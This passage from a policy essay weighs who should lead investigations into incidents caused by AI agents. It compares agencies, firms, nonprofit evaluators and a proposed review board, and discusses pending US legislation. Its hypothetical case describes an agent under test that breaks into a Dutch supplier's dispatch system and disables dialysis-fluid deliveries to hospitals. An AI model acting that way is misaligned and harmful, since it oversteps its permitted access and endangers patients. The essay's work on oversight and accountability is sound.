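The present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed will lapse. Markey's bill came from one party. AIP's page on Warner's bill, *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026), lists no co-sponsors. The bipartisan bill for a cyber and AI review board, introduced in November, may have better prospects. DiMolfetta connects it to a series of technology outages, and reports that lawmakers were also proposing safeguards for the federal government's own AI agents and closer coordination between CISA and technology providers. Companies that have never trained an AI model also suffer outages, so a board that dealt with both outages and AI might attract wider support, though it might have less time for agents.

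Interest in AI safety is growing in the House, where a new caucus began in November with 26 members, seven of them Republicans, according to Smalley (2026) in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*. Moran is one of its three chairs. Smalley also describes the White House as steadfastly opposed to regulating AI. The Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan draft bill, drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). A bill that only created an investigating body would have fewer provisions to oppose.

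Congress should create such a body by law. The Department of Homeland Security drafted *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), but the board still operated under a presidential order when the next administration dismissed its members. Fixed terms and Senate confirmation, as in Markey's bill, would make such dismissals harder, though a president could still keep the board from working by declining to nominate anyone.

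### Six possible leaders

Until there is a new board, the lead investigator has to come from an existing body. The lead decides what to ask, whom to interview and when the work is finished, so the choice of lead affects the findings even if everyone cooperates.

| Leader | Power to compel | Independence | Skill | Speed | Who would trust the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed organization | Its own staff and systems | Low, since it may seek compensation | Strong on the damage, weak on the model | Hours | Its customers, for what happened on its systems |
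| Developer | Its own staff and systems | Lowest | Strongest on the model | Hours, once it knows | Few outsiders, on its own conduct |
| Jointly hired firm | Whatever the contract grants | Fair, if both sides pay and approve the questions | Strong on computer forensics, uneven on models | Weeks to appoint | Both companies, though perhaps not other victims |
| Nonprofit evaluator | None | Fair, but it needs future access | Strong on models, weaker on the victim's systems | Days, if the developer agrees | Researchers and much of the public |
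| Existing agency | Strong at home | High from the companies, less so from politics | Strong on law, uneven on models | Usually months | Courts and the public, but cautious witnesses |
| New board | Strong at home, if the law provides it | High, if members have fixed terms | Good, once it has recruited | Weeks for facts, a year or more for causes | Potentially everyone, after it has a record |

These ratings are judgements, and a good contract or a bad appointment could change several of them. The most important gap is that agencies with the power to compel evidence may not know how to analyse it. A nonprofit such as METR has the skill but can't demand the evidence. An agency could close much of this gap now by hiring a nonprofit or a university team to analyse the evidence it subpoenas. A new board would probably have to do the same in its first years.

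There is also a trade-off between speed and trust. The two companies can start within hours, but each is reporting partly on itself. Outsiders would be more credible, but they arrive after the data in the affected machines' memory has been lost. The companies should therefore collect evidence for an investigator before one has been chosen.

### A hospital supplier abroad

In a hypothetical case, an American developer is testing an agent on machines rented from an American cloud company. One Friday night, the agent gets into the dispatch system of a Dutch firm that delivers dialysis fluid to 40 hospitals, and disables it. The hospitals have four days' supply, so the choice of who leads the investigation is urgent.

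If the Dutch firm leads, it can close the agent's account that night, send out lorries using paper lists, and copy the disabled server before rebuilding it. By Sunday it knows what broke and has a network address belonging to the cloud company. The cloud company forwards the complaint to its customer but won't name them without a legal order, so the firm can protect the hospitals but can't tell whose agent it was or whether it will come back.

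The developer could answer both questions within an hour if the complaint reached someone on duty. It could find the run, stop the related ones and tell the Dutch firm what the agent had changed. But if it then led the whole inquiry, it would also choose whether to report on a confused agent or on a manager who had ignored an alert on Thursday, and nobody in the Netherlands could tell that it had made that choice.

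The border would hinder a jointly hired firm less than a government, because two companies can agree to send the firm their records. The developer can also ask the cloud company for logs about its own account. But the contract might take two weeks to negotiate, and by then the hospitals would have either received their fluid or run out. The hospitals would have no say in which questions the firm investigated unless the contract gave them one. If the developer withdrew when the findings became embarrassing, the firm would have a claim for breach of contract, but its report would be unfinished.

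A nonprofit evaluator would be the best outsider to read the transcript and rerun the model. It might find that the agent stopped whenever the dispatch system displayed the word "hospital". That would suggest an immediate change to the test and a longer inquiry into training. But the evaluator would know little about Dutch dispatch software, and it would depend on the developer for the transcript, the weights and permission to return.

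Among existing agencies, the Dutch police have the clearest claim to lead, since the harm happened in their country. Under the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty that both countries have joined, they can use a 24-hour contact point to ask the United States to preserve the cloud company's records for at least 60 days. Getting the contents requires a further request, which can take months. The FBI could move faster in a case of its own, but it might close that case once it was clear that nobody had intended the attack. The FTC could ask whether the developer had misled anyone about its safeguards. None of these agencies would have a duty to explain the cause to the hospitals.

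A new US board on Markey's model could subpoena the developer, the cloud company and their staff. But it might have no reason to open a case, because a Dutch supplier is unlikely to count as a federal system or as American critical infrastructure. A Dutch board would have good reason to investigate but couldn't compel the developer to answer. The Kill Switch Act wouldn't help either if the test exclusion applied.

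The best arrangement would borrow from Annex 13, with a Dutch body leading and an American one collecting evidence on its behalf. The American law would have to let harm abroad alone trigger an investigation when the developer or the records are in the United States. Without such a law, the most realistic choice is a jointly hired firm, with a nonprofit examining the model, because parties in both countries can sign a contract within weeks. The Dutch police should still ask for the records to be frozen that weekend, which would leave the developer less to gain from refusing to sign.

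### When the lead should change

In the dialysis case, the lead should change between Friday night and the final report. During the first weekend, the Dutch firm should control its own recovery and the developer should control its models. Neither should wait for permission from the other or from an investigator, but each should copy evidence first if there is time. Once the danger has passed, both should stop leading the inquiry into the cause and staff decisions but continue to supply evidence and explanations.

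Who should lead depends on the severity of the case. For the overwritten price list, the insurer and the parts supplier could exchange records, agree on a timeline and ask a shared expert to settle any differences, since a public inquiry would cost more than the damage. In the dialysis case, people who had no dealings with either company could have died. That case should go to a public body as soon as a hospital has to postpone treatment, or is likely to, whatever the supplier's financial loss.

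Some events should escalate a case even when the damage is small. One is a refusal to share evidence, which only a public authority can overcome. Another is a second victim, because an agreement between the first two companies can't bind a third. A third is a near miss in which the developer's safeguards played no part in preventing the harm. If a Dutch night manager had happened to see the agent at work and pulled out a cable, the hospitals would have lost nothing, but the same agent could have reached another supplier the next night.

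The police should lead if there is evidence that a person directed the attack. Depending on the country's law, they might also lead if someone died, because prosecutors may have to consider negligence. The safety investigators should then keep their own copies of the evidence and continue any work that doesn't interfere with the police investigation, since other hospitals still need to know whether the model is safe. If the police conclude that nobody intended the harm, they should hand the lead back by a date that both bodies agreed on when the police took over.

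When the lead investigator changes, witnesses have to repeat themselves and the new team has to learn the systems. A company that dislikes the first investigator may also try to provoke a change, so the developer shouldn't be able to trigger a handover alone or choose the successor. The outgoing leader should pass on the hashes, the custody record and a list of unanswered questions on the day it steps down, and at least one of its staff should stay until the new team can navigate the logs.
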